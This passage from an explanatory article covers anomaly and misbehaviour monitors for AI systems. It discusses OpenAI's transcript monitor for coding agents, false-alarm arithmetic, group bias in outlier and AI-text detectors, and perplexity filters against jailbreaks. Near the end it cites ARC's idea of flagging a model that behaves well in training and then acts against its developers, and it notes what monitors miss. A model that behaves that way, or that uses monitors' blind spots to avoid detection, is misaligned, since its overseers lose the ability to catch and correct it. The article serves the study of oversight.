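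OpenAI monitors its own coding agents using a language model that reviews transcripts for misbehaviour, rather than an anomaly score. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitoring covered tens of millions of trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. That is at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories, far below the 1% false-alarm rate in the example. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but this doesn't show how much misbehaviour both the monitor and the employees missed.

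### Who gets flagged

False alarms do not fall evenly on users. In the example of a million actions, suppose that 5% of users have unusual habits and take 5% of the harmless actions, and that 5% of those actions trigger false alarms. These users then receive about 2,500 of the 9,999 false alarms, or a quarter. The overall false-alarm rate is 1%, but it is 5% for these users and about 0.8% for everyone else. If alarms are independent, a user with unusual habits has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 harmless actions, compared with 15% for other users.

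Research on outlier detection in general gives reasons to expect such gaps. In *FairOD* (2021), Shubhranshu Shekhar, Neil Shah and Leman Akoglu point out that outlier detection methods are designed to find rare cases, and members of minority groups are rare in most datasets. If group membership is unrelated to fraud or crime, flagging a minority group's members more often is unjust.

In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024), Xueying Ding, Rui Xi and Leman Akoglu looked for the causes of unfairness in outlier detection. They altered datasets in controlled ways, for example by under-representing one group or making its measurements noisier. Every detection method they tested became unfair under some of these changes, but the changes that caused unfairness varied by method. They conclude that the data are only partly responsible, because groups can differ naturally in how varied they are, and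 a method's design determines whether that difference leads to more alerts.

A perplexity check on prompts could wrongly flag speakers of a dialect. Developers have tried such checks because some attacks on chatbots contain strings of gibberish. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Neel Jain and colleagues found that one such check also flagged roughly one in ten ordinary prompts, and they considered it too heavy-handed to use alone.

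As a rough estimate, using the assumptions in "What a perplexity cutoff could do to a dialect", a threshold that flags 1% of harmless Mainstream prompts would flag about 11% of harmless AAL prompts. The same could happen to prompts in any language that the scoring model predicts poorly.

A separate reference set for each group or user would reduce these gaps. But if a monitor compares users only with their own past, someone who has always misused the system will look normal. Flagging the same share of each group isn't always fair either, because some groups may do harm more often than others. Comparing false-alarm rates would be better, but someone would have to check enough alerts in each group to know which were false.

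### When predictable writing is suspicious

Programs that try to detect AI-written text often treat low perplexity, rather than high, as a sign that a person didn't write it, because language models tend to write predictable text. This can penalise people writing in a second language, who may use a smaller vocabulary and more familiar phrases.

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an exam for learners of English. On average, the detectors misclassified about 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they correctly classified nearly all of a set of essays by US eighth-graders as human-written.

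That was a small test of early detectors. Yang Jiang and colleagues (2024) later trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. These detectors, however, were almost perfectly accurate and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. Training on writing from the same exam probably helped, because the detectors learned what human essays look like in that setting. The bias is therefore avoidable, but a good result on one exam doesn't show that a general-purpose detector is fair.

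Scores for how predictable a text is don't measure whether its writer has done anything wrong. A security monitor may flag a person's prompt as too surprising because it mixes two languages, while an AI-text detector may flag the same person's careful essay as too predictable because it uses simple English.

### Reviewing alerts instead of acting on them

The case for monitoring unusual behaviour is much stronger if an alert only leads to a review. Spending five minutes on each of the 10,089 alerts in the example would take about 840 hours, or a little over nine hours for each harmful action found. That may be worthwhile if the actions could do serious damage. If the monitor blocked every flagged action instead, it would stop 9,999 harmless tasks.

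A second check that takes little compute can reduce the work of reviewing alerts. If it also detects 90% of harmful actions, raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones, and makes errors independently of the first check, 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones remain. Some requests may be hard for both checks to classify, so their errors probably won't be fully independent and the real gain would be smaller. Jain and colleagues similarly suggest that a perplexity check could still be useful if high-perplexity prompts went to further checks instead of being rejected outright.

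Reviews burden users too. *Detecting Shadow AI* points out that a false alarm may take an analyst only a few minutes, but a notice that the user must acknowledge interrupts someone who did nothing wrong. Reviewers also read users' work, and they would read the work of people with unusual habits more often.

The other argument for these monitors is that developers can't list every possible failure in advance. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu, who worked on ARC's proposal, asks whether we can detect bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like. An anomaly score might catch a kind of failure that developers left off a checklist because they hadn't thought of it, although no score can catch every kind. ARC suggests that its method might also help with a model that behaves well in training and then acts against its developers once in use. If a monitor flagged the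 change, the developers could shut the model down and retrain it. ARC acknowledges that this may not be enough when even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic.

Reviewers would also need to read some of the actions that raise no alert, because anomaly scores can't reveal harm that has become routine. For the coding agent described at the start, a random sample of 200 usual actions would have a 98% chance of including at least one harmful action. In the example of a million actions, a sample of the same size would almost certainly include none, because only about one unflagged action in 99,000 is harmful.
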